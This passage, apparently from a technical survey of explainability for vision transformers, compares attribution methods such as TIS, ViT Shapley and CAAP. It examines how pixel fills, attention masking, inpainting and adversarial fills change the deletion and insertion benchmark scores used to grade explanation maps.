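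Transformer Input Sampling (TIS) also makes masks from the model's features, but applies them by dropping tokens. In *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, Englebert, Stassin and colleagues collect the activations of every layer, which gives 12 × 768 = 9,216 maps for a Base model, and group them into 1,024 clusters. For each cluster, they keep the 98 patches with the highest values and drop the other 98 tokens after adding the position embeddings and before the first layer. A patch's score is the average probability of the label over the subsets that contain it. Because each run uses half the tokens, the 1,024 runs take roughly as much computation as 500 ordinary ones. Englebert and colleagues found that 128 masks already gave good results.

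They argue that dropping tokens avoids unusual inputs. It does avoid black squares and silhouettes, but each run drops half of the patches, and Covert and colleagues saw the probabilities of untuned networks begin to drift when only a quarter were missing. Because every subset is the same size, however, a side effect that depends only on the number of missing tokens cannot change the order of the scores. The same is true of Shapley values.

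The averaging can credit the wrong patches, because the subsets follow the network's features and some patches nearly always appear together. If a patch of grass usually enters the same subsets as the dog's head, the grass gets much of the credit that belongs to the head. Random subsets separate such patches better but need more runs.

Englebert and colleagues evaluated TIS with a different operation from the one that produces its maps. They ran insertion and deletion tests on the pixels of 5,000 ImageNet images, using four fills (blur, random values, black and the mean colour), and reported better results than existing methods on several measures. These results are more persuasive than they would be if the same operation had produced and evaluated the maps.

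Vision DiffMask (Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos et al., 2023) trains a gating mechanism that uses the classifier's hidden activations to predict the smallest set of patches that preserves its output probabilities. This objective treats redundancy differently from the other methods, because if either of two patches is enough to recognise a dog, the smallest sufficient set contains only one of them. A patch left out of the set may therefore still be relevant. Nalmpantis and colleagues tested the method partly on a faithfulness task they designed.

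### A second network that estimates Shapley values

ViT Shapley, the method of Covert and colleagues, estimates Shapley values with a second vision transformer, the explainer. The explainer receives the full image and returns a score $\phi_i$ for every patch and every label in one run. It never sees a correct Shapley value during training. Instead it learns to make the scores of the visible patches add up to the probability they produce:

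$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \textstyle\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\big)^2\Big], \qquad \textstyle\sum_{i\in N}\phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$$

Here $v(S)$ comes from the fine-tuned surrogate with attention masking. The earlier example with two redundant patches shows why this works. Each patch alone adds 0.8 to the output, but the two scores must add up to 0.8. The squared error is smallest when both scores are 0.4, which is each patch's Shapley value.

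Training draws sets $S$ of one patch, or of all but one, about 49 times as often as sets of 98. The explainer therefore learns a great deal from nearly empty images. An untuned network is least reliable on these images, so the method depends on the surrogate.

Covert and colleagues prove that the average error of the 196 scores, measured as a Euclidean distance, is at most

$$\sqrt{2H_{195}\,(\mathcal{L}-\mathcal{L}^*)}$$

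where $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss of the exact Shapley values and $H_{195} = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1{195} \approx 5.85$. Lowering the loss to its minimum thus brings the error to zero. As a guarantee for a particular explainer the bound is weak. A loss just 0.01 above the minimum allows an error of 0.34, while a gain of 0.8 shared equally among 20 patches is a vector of length 0.18. The minimum is also unknown in practice, and Covert and colleagues do not recommend the bound for measuring accuracy.

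The explainer's error was measured directly by comparing its scores with converged KernelSHAP values on 100 ImageNette images. The correlation was nearly 0.8 for the correct label. KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 model runs to reach the same accuracy, or 40,000 with more efficient sampling.

The table gives the areas under the deletion and insertion curves for some of the methods compared. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes relevance backwards from the output through the layers.

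| Method | Deletion, ImageNette | Deletion, X-rays | Insertion, ImageNette | Insertion, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.691 | 0.307 | 0.985 | 0.971 |
| LRP | 0.779 | 0.551 | 0.967 | 0.900 |
| RISE | 0.860 | 0.573 | 0.977 | 0.957 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.917 | 0.694 | 0.969 | 0.926 |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.847 | 0.951 | 0.849 |

ViT Shapley leads in every column, and by a wide margin on deletion. But its explainer again had an advantage, because it was trained with the same fine-tuned masked classifier used to score the maps. RISE and leave-one-out made their maps by setting pixels to zero, which is not how regions were removed during scoring. Running both methods on the fine-tuned classifier with attention masking would show how much of the gap comes from this mismatch. The mismatch is unlikely to explain the whole lead, since ViT Shapley also did best with the separate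 evaluator.

The converged KernelSHAP values did better still, with a deletion area of 0.589 on their 100 images. The explainer's approximation therefore seems to worsen the score, although the smaller sample makes the size of the difference uncertain.

Another of their measures removes random sets of patches of all sizes and correlates the fall in probability with the sum of the removed patches' scores. It is less informative than it looks. For the correct label on ImageNette, ViT Shapley reached 0.711, but SmoothGrad, a gradient method, reached 0.703 even though its deletion area of 0.942 was close to that of a random order. SmoothGrad's scores in this experiment were never negative, so their sum grows as more patches are removed, as does the fall in probability. Any map without negative scores probably gets a similar result. For incorrect labels, whose probability tends to rise as evidence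 for the correct one is removed, SmoothGrad's correlation was −0.683 and ViT Shapley's was 0.672. These results are much better evidence that the explainer's scores are specific to a label.

Training the explainer took about 19 hours on ImageNette and 60 on the X-rays, after which each explanation took about 10 milliseconds. RISE took 8.2 seconds per image, so on ImageNette the explainer saves time overall after roughly 8,300 images, not counting the time to fine-tune the surrogate. Compared with KernelSHAP, which took between 30 minutes and 2 hours per image, it saves time after 10 to 40 images. Xie and colleagues object that training takes too much computation to evaluate the method on a dataset as large as ImageNet, and that the explainer is a black box that may itself need explaining.

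The explainer also describes the surrogate, which may rely on different patches than the original classifier does. Covert and colleagues avoided this problem in one experiment by explaining a classifier trained with random masks from the start. ViT Shapley again had the lowest deletion area, 0.736, compared with 0.793 for RISE and 0.806 for LRP. Its lead was smaller than with the surrogate, but the scores apply to the classifier itself.

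### Copying a patch's activations into a blank image

CAAP, the method of Izadi and colleagues, works by insertion. It borrows activation patching from research on the internal workings of language models, in which an experimenter copies activations from one run of a network into another and observes the output. CAAP scores a patch as follows:

1. Run the network on the photograph and store every token's activations in every layer.
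2. Do the same for a plain white image.
3. In the run of the white image, replace the activations at the patch and its eight neighbours with those from the photograph, in the first two thirds of the layers.
4. Recompute the class token, which now attends to nine positions from the photograph and to white patches everywhere else.
5. Use the resulting score of the label as the attribution.

In a large model with 24 layers, the copying covers the first 16, and the nine tokens then continue through the remaining eight. The white tokens keep their stored activations throughout, so the program can compute one class token for each patch in parallel. A whole map therefore takes one run on the photograph and one larger run with many class tokens.

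This score measures whether a small region is enough for the label, so two redundant patches can both score highly. Each score covers a block of nine patches, which limits the resolution to 48 by 48 pixels in a network with 16-pixel patches. Copying a single token worked worst of the variants Izadi and colleagues tried.

They graded the maps on 500 ImageNet images with pixel occlusion. Deletion replaced pixels with a constant fill, and insertion started from a blurred image. The table shows the insertion area minus the deletion area, in percentage points. Libra IxG+ multiplies inputs by gradients after correcting how the gradients pass through the transformer's nonlinear steps. "Pixel block", a control from the same paper, pastes the same three by three block of patches onto a white image and runs the network normally.

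| Method | ViT-L | CLIP-L | DINOv2-L | DeiT3-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAAP | 30.75 | 41.52 | 36.98 | 33.28 |
| Libra IxG+ | 19.22 | 30.97 | 14.18 | 35.77 |
| ViT-CX | 22.79 | 19.38 | 28.51 | 20.43 |
| Pixel block (recalculated) | 13.88 | 31.47 | 29.62 | 31.17 |

CAAP beat every existing method in the comparison by 8 to 11 points on ViT-L, CLIP-L and DINOv2-L, but lost to Libra IxG+ on DeiT3-L. Most of its lead came from deletion. On CLIP-L, its insertion area was 75.88, compared with 75.83 for RISE. On ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images, RISE scored 23.13 and CAAP scored 20.33.

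The differences for the pixel block are recalculated here because the paper's printed values don't match its own insertion and deletion areas. For CLIP-L, the paper reports an insertion area of 75.33 and a deletion area of 43.86, which differ by 31.47, but it lists the difference as 14.93. The other three differences in that row are also too low. If the areas are right, pasting pixels onto white already beats all the existing methods on CLIP-L and DINOv2-L. Copying activations adds another 10 points on CLIP-L, 7 on DINOv2-L, 17 on ViT-L and only 2 on DeiT3-L. Using the printed differences, these gains would be between 11 and 27 points. Part of CAAP's success therefore comes from testing small blocks on an almost empty image, which doesn't require access to the network's internals.

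Izadi and colleagues say that CAAP avoids off-distribution inputs because the copied activations come from an ordinary run on the original photograph. The nine copied tokens and the white tokens are each in-distribution when taken separately, but no image could produce the combination. If nine patches of a photograph lay on a white canvas, they and the white patches would attend to each other, whereas CAAP gives the class token a mixture of two runs that never interacted. Izadi and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that the combined state does not follow the normal distribution of activations, but say that this does no harm in practice.

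In one of their experiments, replacing the white image with a black, mean-coloured, noisy or blurred one hardly changed the deletion and insertion scores, so the map probably doesn't depend much on the content of the blank tokens. It could still depend on the mismatch, which every kind of blank image creates. A more direct check would copy the same positions from photographs that don't contain the labelled object. Any high score for the label would then come from the artificial state or from an association with the background.

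The copied activations also carry evidence from other patches. In the example of the dog in its owner's arms, the token for the owner's sleeve may have picked up the dog's features through attention by the 16th layer. Copying the sleeve's activations into the white image can bring in those features and raise the probability of the breed. CAAP would then mark the sleeve as important, although covering it in the photograph might not change that probability. The map shows where the network holds evidence after 16 layers, which may differ from where the evidence was in the picture. Attention masking from the first layer avoids this problem.

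Izadi and colleagues regard some of this mixing as useful, because patches of one object exchange information and a patch's role in the prediction depends on its context. They stop copying after two thirds of the layers to limit mixing with the background. Their measurements support the general idea. Attention within objects was strongest relative to attention to the background around the middle layers, although some attention also passes between objects and background in earlier layers. They tested the cutoff on the same 500 images and with the same scores they used to compare CAAP with other methods. This gives CAAP a small advantage, though the results changed little over a wide range of cutoffs.

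The background tokens that Darcet and colleagues found storing information about the whole image could make the problem worse. Consistent with this, CAAP's highest-scoring point on DINOv2-L fell inside the object in only 41% of images, compared with 52% for the pixel block, which can't bring in evidence from the rest of the photograph. This evidence is weak because each percentage has a margin of about 4 points, and CAAP did better than the pixel block on this measure for the other three networks. A better test would be to run CAAP on a version of DINOv2 trained with registers, which doesn't have these long patch tokens.

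## Benchmarks that grade explanations under several removal operations

Maps based on gradients or attention do not depend on how a test removes patches, so researchers can make them once and grade them with several removal operations. If the network and images also stay the same, any change in the ranking comes from the removal operation. Most such studies compare only pixel fills, but one on breast MRI includes attention masking.

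### Breast MRI scans under four operations

Poolpol and colleagues trained a classifier to label breast MRI scans "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". A pretrained vision transformer, DINOv3, processes each slice of a scan, and a second transformer combines the results into one prediction. The classifier labelled 57% of the 116 test scans correctly.

They made maps of these scans with four gradient-based methods, removed patches in steps of 5% from most to least important, and computed the area under the confidence curve. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM, and the other three combine gradients with attention weights. The table gives the deletion area averaged over the three classes (lower is better).

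| Order of removal | Black | White | Scan's minimum intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Random minus best | 0.009 | 0.077 | 0.153 | 0.176 |

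Poolpol and colleagues recommend attention masking. It removes a patch completely, leaves the other intensities unchanged, and separates the methods most clearly. They suspect that fixed fills make the methods look similar to a random order because the altered scans are so unlike the training data.

These results support avoiding extreme fills more strongly than they support using attention masking. Of the three fills, only the scan's minimum intensity lies within the normal range. With that fill, the best method beat the random order by 0.153, or 32% of the random order's area. With attention masking, the margin was 0.176, or 34%. Most of the improvement over black therefore came from using a plausible intensity, which doesn't require access to the attention layers.

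The black fill probably stopped the classifier from responding to the scans at all. If each curve tracks the probability of the scan's true class, a classifier that gave every scan the same three probabilities would average 0.333 across the classes. Removing regions in random order with black fill averaged 0.355, so the curve must have fallen close to 0.333 within the first few steps.

The table shows little sign that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the operation, although the paper concludes that it does. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout take the first two places in every column and never differ by more than 0.010. HiResCAM is always the worst of the five. Grad-SAM and GMAR swap places, but they are never more than 0.004 apart. The operation mainly changes how far the methods are from the random order.

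GMAR may be an exception, because the paper reports its deletion area under attention masking as 0.412 in one table and about 0.446 in another. The other methods have the same values in both tables. If 0.446 is correct, GMAR ranks below HiResCAM, which would be the clearest change of rank in the study. The value of 0.412 and its confidence interval are the same as Grad-SAM's, so a copying error is possible.

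A wide separation between methods doesn't prove that a test is accurate. A test that favoured compact maps regardless of their content could also separate the methods widely, and nobody knows the correct ranking for this classifier. The study compared the four operations only on deletion. It tested insertion only with attention masking, where Grad-CAM scored 0.637 and the random order 0.505.

The choice of class affected Grad-CAM's score more than most changes of removal operation did. Some attention maps are the same for every label, so Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient method's maps over the three classes to allow a fair comparison. Under attention masking, averaging raised Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, which was worse than every other averaged method. A benchmark that compares ordinary Grad-CAM with plain attention maps therefore partly measures the benefit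 of being given the label to explain.

### Eleven fills and the problem with insertion

*Back to the Baseline* tested more fills and more methods, but not attention masking. Its main experiment used a ResNet-50, more than 15 attribution methods and 11 fills, including single colours, random noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled frequency components of the image. The deletion rankings differed so much between fills that someone could choose a fill to favour a particular method. The insertion rankings, based on 14,000 explanations, were much more stable. This contrast between deletion and insertion was weaker on a vision transformer.

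The paper warns that this stability is not a reason to trust insertion. About 80% of the insertion score came from images that were far from the training data by the paper's nearest-neighbour measure, while about 80% of the deletion score came from images close to it. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of fill, so the paper suggests that it favours maps that produce images resembling the training data in the fewest steps. Such maps could score well with every fill without being the most faithful.

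A deletion ranking can depend mainly on heavily altered images even if most of the deletion area comes from nearly intact ones. In the earlier invented example of maps A and B, images with at most a quarter of their content missing account for 56% of map A's deletion area. They account for only 20% of the difference between the two maps, because the curves are furthest apart when half of the image is gone. This dependence on heavily altered images may help explain why the deletion rankings were so unstable.

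When the researchers gave a ResNet-50 images containing only fill, it also labeled most of them with high confidence. A deletion curve can therefore end at an image that the network classifies as a particular object.

The paper's own fill, described earlier, is meant to avoid this. An optimiser makes it by adjusting only the phases of an image's frequencies, and the result looked very different for each of nine networks.

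The fill achieves a better trade-off partly because of how the researchers made it. Their measures of removal and closeness both depend directly on the features that the optimiser pushes towards zero. They acknowledge that the optimiser may not find the best solution. Each network needs its own fill, so comparing networks would also mean changing the fill. The experiments don't establish that using the fill ranks explanation methods more accurately.

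### Removing patches from both ends

Some disagreement between fills may come from looking at only one end of the ranking. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) graded six attribution methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet images under 40 conditions, which combined five fills, four segment sizes and two versions of ResNet-50. Removing the most important segments first gave 17 different rankings of the methods, and removing the least important first gave 23.

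Removing the least important segments first produces the same images as insertion, in reverse order, so the area is the same. Blücher and colleagues subtract the deletion area from the insertion area and call the result the symmetric relevance gain. Ranking the methods by this difference reduced the number of different rankings to seven, which disagreed only on the order of neighbouring methods near the bottom of the list.

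Their explanation depends on the area for a random order, $R$. Areas lie between 0 and 1, so a method can beat the random order by at most $R$ on deletion and $1-R$ on insertion. A harsh fill makes the network fail early, so $R$ is small. If $R$ is 0.2, methods that beat the random order have areas between 0 and 0.2 on deletion and between 0.2 and 1 on insertion. With a mild fill and an $R$ of 0.8, deletion has the wider range. The experiments fit this explanation, as the spread between methods correlated with $R$ at 0.88 on deletion and −0.92 on insertion.

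The breast MRI results may partly reflect the same effect. The random order scored 0.355 with black and 0.512 with attention masking, so deletion had more room to separate the methods under masking. Some of the differences that disappeared under the black fill might appear in an insertion test, and running one with all four operations would show whether they do.

Subtracting the two areas also cancels any side effect that depends only on how many patches are missing, because both curves have the same number missing at each step. It doesn't cancel effects that depend on which patches are missing, such as when scattered black squares change the model's output more than one block does.

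*Back to the Baseline* repeated the test with 12 methods and 10 fills, and the ranking by the difference still changed with the fill. The paper suggests that Blücher and colleagues saw more stability because their fills removed relatively little information. The number of methods may also matter, because 12 methods form 66 pairs that can swap places, compared with 15 pairs for six methods, which makes identical rankings less likely. Subtracting the areas seems to reduce the influence of the fill, but the choice of fill still matters.

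Blücher and colleagues also treat a high $R$ as a sign that an operation is reliable, because the network still recognises the original object in the partial images. But $R$ also rises when an operation fails to remove the evidence, and would be highest for an operation that changed nothing. The highest values in their ResNet experiments came from a diffusion model, which repaints the missing region and may have raised $R$ partly by repainting the object itself.

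Their experiment on a vision transformer avoids part of this ambiguity. They compared token dropping with five pixel fills, and it gave almost the same random-order curve as the diffusion model and similar features in the remaining tokens. Token dropping leaves none of the removed content behind, so incomplete removal can't explain its high $R$. This is good evidence that dropping tokens disrupts the network less than the cruder fills. However, they didn't use token dropping to grade attribution maps.

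### Painting out parts of an object

Badisa and Channappayya (2024), in *Inpainting the Gaps*, tried to make a test with more natural images by removing whole parts of objects. They used ImageNet photographs in which people had outlined the parts, and a generator painted over each part with background. They report that the inpainted images were closer to the original photographs than images with masked pixels were, as measured by a distance between datasets.

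They chose MI-GAN as the generator partly because it filled the removed region with plausible background, whereas two others they tried, LaMa and ZITS, could restore the missing part. This choice moves away from the conditional average, because the most likely content above a dog's neck is a dog's head, and a test of whether the classifier needs the head has to leave it out.

The test removes only parts of the object, so a map that correctly shows a classifier relying on the background, such as snow or a road, gets no credit for it.

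Badisa and Channappayya graded maps on four vision transformers that differed in size or training. They measured accuracy as they removed the parts in order of importance, once starting with the most important and once with the least important. Their score, like that of Blücher and colleagues, is the average accuracy with the least important parts removed first minus the average with the most important removed first. Transformer Attribution came second of eight methods on a ViT-Base, at 4.2 percentage points, but last on a transformer trained with DINO, a method that learns from unlabelled images, at 0.8 points. The ranking can therefore change substantially between networks even when the removal operation stays the same.

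The paper also concludes that masking pixels had given some methods an unfair advantage. Its main example is Beyond Intuition, which performed best in masking tests but was less clearly the best when parts were painted out. The paper doesn't give scores for both operations on the same images, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the operation.

The benefit of more natural images also varied between networks. Painting parts out preserved the ViT-Base's logits better than masking pixels did, but it made little difference for DINO or for MAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden patches. Badisa and Channappayya attribute the small difference in these two networks to training on patches and partial views. This fits the earlier evidence that how much a fill harms a network depends on how the network was trained.

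### Replacing pixels with adversarial ones

*AIM* (adversarial information masking; Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026) replaces pixels in an image with the corresponding pixels from an adversarial copy, so the fill is not meant to look empty. An optimiser makes a copy of each image with limited changes chosen to make the network misclassify it. The researchers set the size of these changes so that the full adversarial copies reduce the network's accuracy to about chance.

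They compared this with zeros and with a version of ROAD's interpolation. The image experiments covered three convolutional networks and three datasets. In each cell below, the first number is the share of the possible accuracy loss that occurs when the most important pixels are removed first. The second is the share of accuracy that remains when the least important pixels are removed first. Both are averages over removals of up to half the image, and higher is better.

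| Order of removal | Zeros | Interpolation | Adversarial pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.762 / 0.788 | 0.800 / 0.783 | 0.724 / 0.808 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.843 / 0.542 | 0.702 / 0.724 | 0.672 / 0.721 |
| Random | 0.763 / 0.226 | 0.535 / 0.487 | 0.527 / 0.473 |

When removed pixels are set to zero, the best method depends on the direction of removal. Integrated gradients does best when the most important pixels go first, and Grad-CAM does no better than a random order. When the least important pixels go first, Grad-CAM is far ahead. This is probably because integrated gradients and the random order scatter the zeros over the image, while Grad-CAM removes a compact region. Balasubramanian and Feizi saw the same effect with scattered black patches. Interpolation and adversarial pixels favour Grad-CAM in either direction, so the disagreement comes mainly from the zeros.

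Hsieh and colleagues measured this disagreement with the rank correlation between methods' results in the two directions. When removed pixels were replaced with zeros, the correlation was negative for six of the nine combinations of network and dataset, so methods that did well in one direction tended to do badly in the other. Adversarial pixels gave the highest correlation in five combinations. Interpolation gave the highest in the other four, including all three on ImageNet, so adversarial pixels have no clear advantage over interpolation for photographs.

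Their second check compares the two directions for a random order and treats any difference as bias in the fill. But reversing a random order gives another random order, so the expected difference is zero for every fill, however harmful. In the image experiments, the average difference was −0.001 for zeros and 0.000 for adversarial pixels. Zeros therefore pass the check, even though Grad-CAM ranks no higher than a random order in one direction when zeros are the fill.

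Adversarial pixels also don't represent absence, because they leave most of the visible content in place and add changes that work against the correct label. A fall in accuracy therefore shows where the network is vulnerable to an attack, which may be related to what it uses in the original image but isn't the same thing. In these image tests, Grad-CAM and its variants did better than maps of the pixel gradients, although those maps might have been expected to have an advantage because the optimiser uses gradients to make the adversarial copy.

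### Recent benchmarks that use one fill

Despite this evidence, benchmarks often base their main results on a single operation. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) graded explanations of classifiers that detect defect patterns on semiconductor wafers. When removed regions were filled with zeros, a small vision transformer explained by attention rollout had a deletion area of 0.211, while three other networks, explained by Grad-CAM, scored between 0.432 and 0.525. The order of the networks reversed when blur replaced the zeros.

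Zero is a more sensible fill here than in most photographs because the background around the wafer is also zero. Even so, the reversal means that the main result depends on which of two common fills is used. Jia and colleagues accept this and describe faithfulness as a joint property of the model, the explanation method and the removal operation.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 attribution methods on eight networks, with one fixed configuration for each measure.

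Papers on explanation methods often use different settings, which makes their results hard to compare. Using the same settings solves that problem, but it can't show whether a ranking would change if the removed regions were filled differently.

One of the benchmark's two faithfulness measures did not distinguish between the methods. It changes random sets of 224 features and correlates the change in the output with the attribution scores of those features. The average scores ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085, with no evidence that any method differed from the others (p = 0.57). If each feature is one pixel, a set covers less area than a single 16 by 16 patch, so the predictions may hardly have changed. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to this configuration.

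The other measure removes features step by step. On the ViT-B/16, RISE (0.089) and occlusion (0.079) scored highest. Both make their maps by altering pixels, as the test does. LIME also alters pixels but scored −0.051, so a similar operation doesn't guarantee a good score.

### When the same operation makes and grades a map

If a benchmark tests an explanation map with the same removal operation used to make it, the operation's side effects recur in the test and are mistaken for evidence that the map is right.

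In the earlier example with patches A, B and C, removal without side effects lowered the logit by 3, 1 and 0, while black squares lowered it by 3, 2 and 4. Suppose attention masking has no side effects here. We make one leave-one-out map with each operation, then grade both maps by rank correlation with the drops measured in each test.

| Map made with | Test with black squares | Test with attention masking |
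|---|---|---|
| Black squares | 1 | −0.5 |
| Attention masking | −0.5 | 1 |

The black-square map gets a perfect score in the black-square test, although it ranks the irrelevant patch C first. The correct map gets −0.5 in that test. In each test, the map made with that test's operation scores higher. Because the table is symmetrical, we can't tell from the scores alone which map is correct.

The wafer study has a similar problem. RISE had a deletion area of about 0.1 for every network, better than attention rollout or Grad-CAM, and Jia and colleagues recommend it as a reference for audits. But RISE darkens pixels towards zero, as the deletion test does, and this shared method may explain some of its lead.

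Blücher and colleagues measured the effect of matching fills for Shapley values on a ResNet-50, with 25 segments per image. They made maps with each of four fills and graded every map with all four. The table shows how much lower each map scored (insertion area minus deletion area) than the map made with the same fill as the test.

| Fill used to make the map | Test: mean colour | Test: random training image | Test: one colour from the image | Test: interpolation |
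|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0 | 0.065 | 0.007 | 0.070 |
| Random training image | 0.001 | 0 | −0.002 | 0.048 |
| One colour from the image | 0.011 | 0.061 | 0 | 0.062 |
| Interpolation | 0.044 | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0 |

The map made with the same fill as the test did best in three of the four tests and was 0.002 behind the best map in the fourth. Using a different fill made the result slightly worse when both fills were single colours, and worse still when the fills differed more. Maps made with random training images did best among the mismatched maps in each of the three tests that used other fills, so they seem to depend least on the fill used to make them.

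A grid like this can separate the advantage of matching from the general quality of a fill. Let $s_{mt}$ be the score of a map made with operation $m$ in a test with operation $t$. For two operations, the average advantage of matching is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{11} - s_{21}) + (s_{22} - s_{12})\big]$$

Each bracket compares two maps within the same test, so it doesn't matter if one test gives higher scores overall. For mean colour and interpolation, the advantage is (0.044 + 0.070)/2 = 0.057.

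The choice of fill can affect comparisons with other methods. In the interpolation test, Shapley values scored 0.47 when made with interpolation and 0.40 when made with the mean colour, while LRP, which removes nothing, scored 0.35. Switching to the mean colour therefore removed more than half of the lead over LRP. Blücher and colleagues reasonably conclude that the matching fill only partly explains why Shapley values are better than LRP here.

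Studies of vision transformers have tested only some combinations of the operation used to make a map and the operation used to grade it. Englebert and colleagues made maps by dropping tokens and graded them with four pixel fills. Covert and colleagues graded RISE maps made with zeroed pixels on a network fine-tuned for attention masking. Neither study made the same kind of map with every operation and graded all of them with every operation.

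A fully crossed design could use four removal operations: black fill, mean-colour fill, generated fill and attention masking. Leave-one-out, LIME and a version of RISE that hides whole patches would each produce a map with every operation, for 12 maps per image. Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, attention rollout and a random order would serve as comparisons that don't depend on a removal operation. Every map would then go through deletion and insertion tests with all four operations. The network, images, target label, patch grid and number of model runs per map would stay the same throughout.

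Grading would require a manageable amount of computation. Testing 16 orders of removal with four operations, using 20 steps in each of two directions, would take 16 × 4 × 2 × 20 = 2,560 classifier runs per image. By comparison, Jia and colleagues used 4,000 runs to make a single RISE map. Most of the remaining computation would go to generating content for every partial image.

Scores would be most informative when the map and the test use different removal operations. If LIME with attention masking did well under black, mean-colour and generated fills, its success could not come from matching the test. Black and mean-colour fills both leave uniform squares with visible edges and may share side effects, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than agreement between a pixel fill and attention masking, which leaves no squares.

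Repeating the grid on a network fine-tuned with all four operations would help identify the cause of any matching advantage. If the cause is unfamiliar inputs, the advantage should shrink after fine-tuning. Some of it might remain, because different fills can give different rankings even in a linear model.
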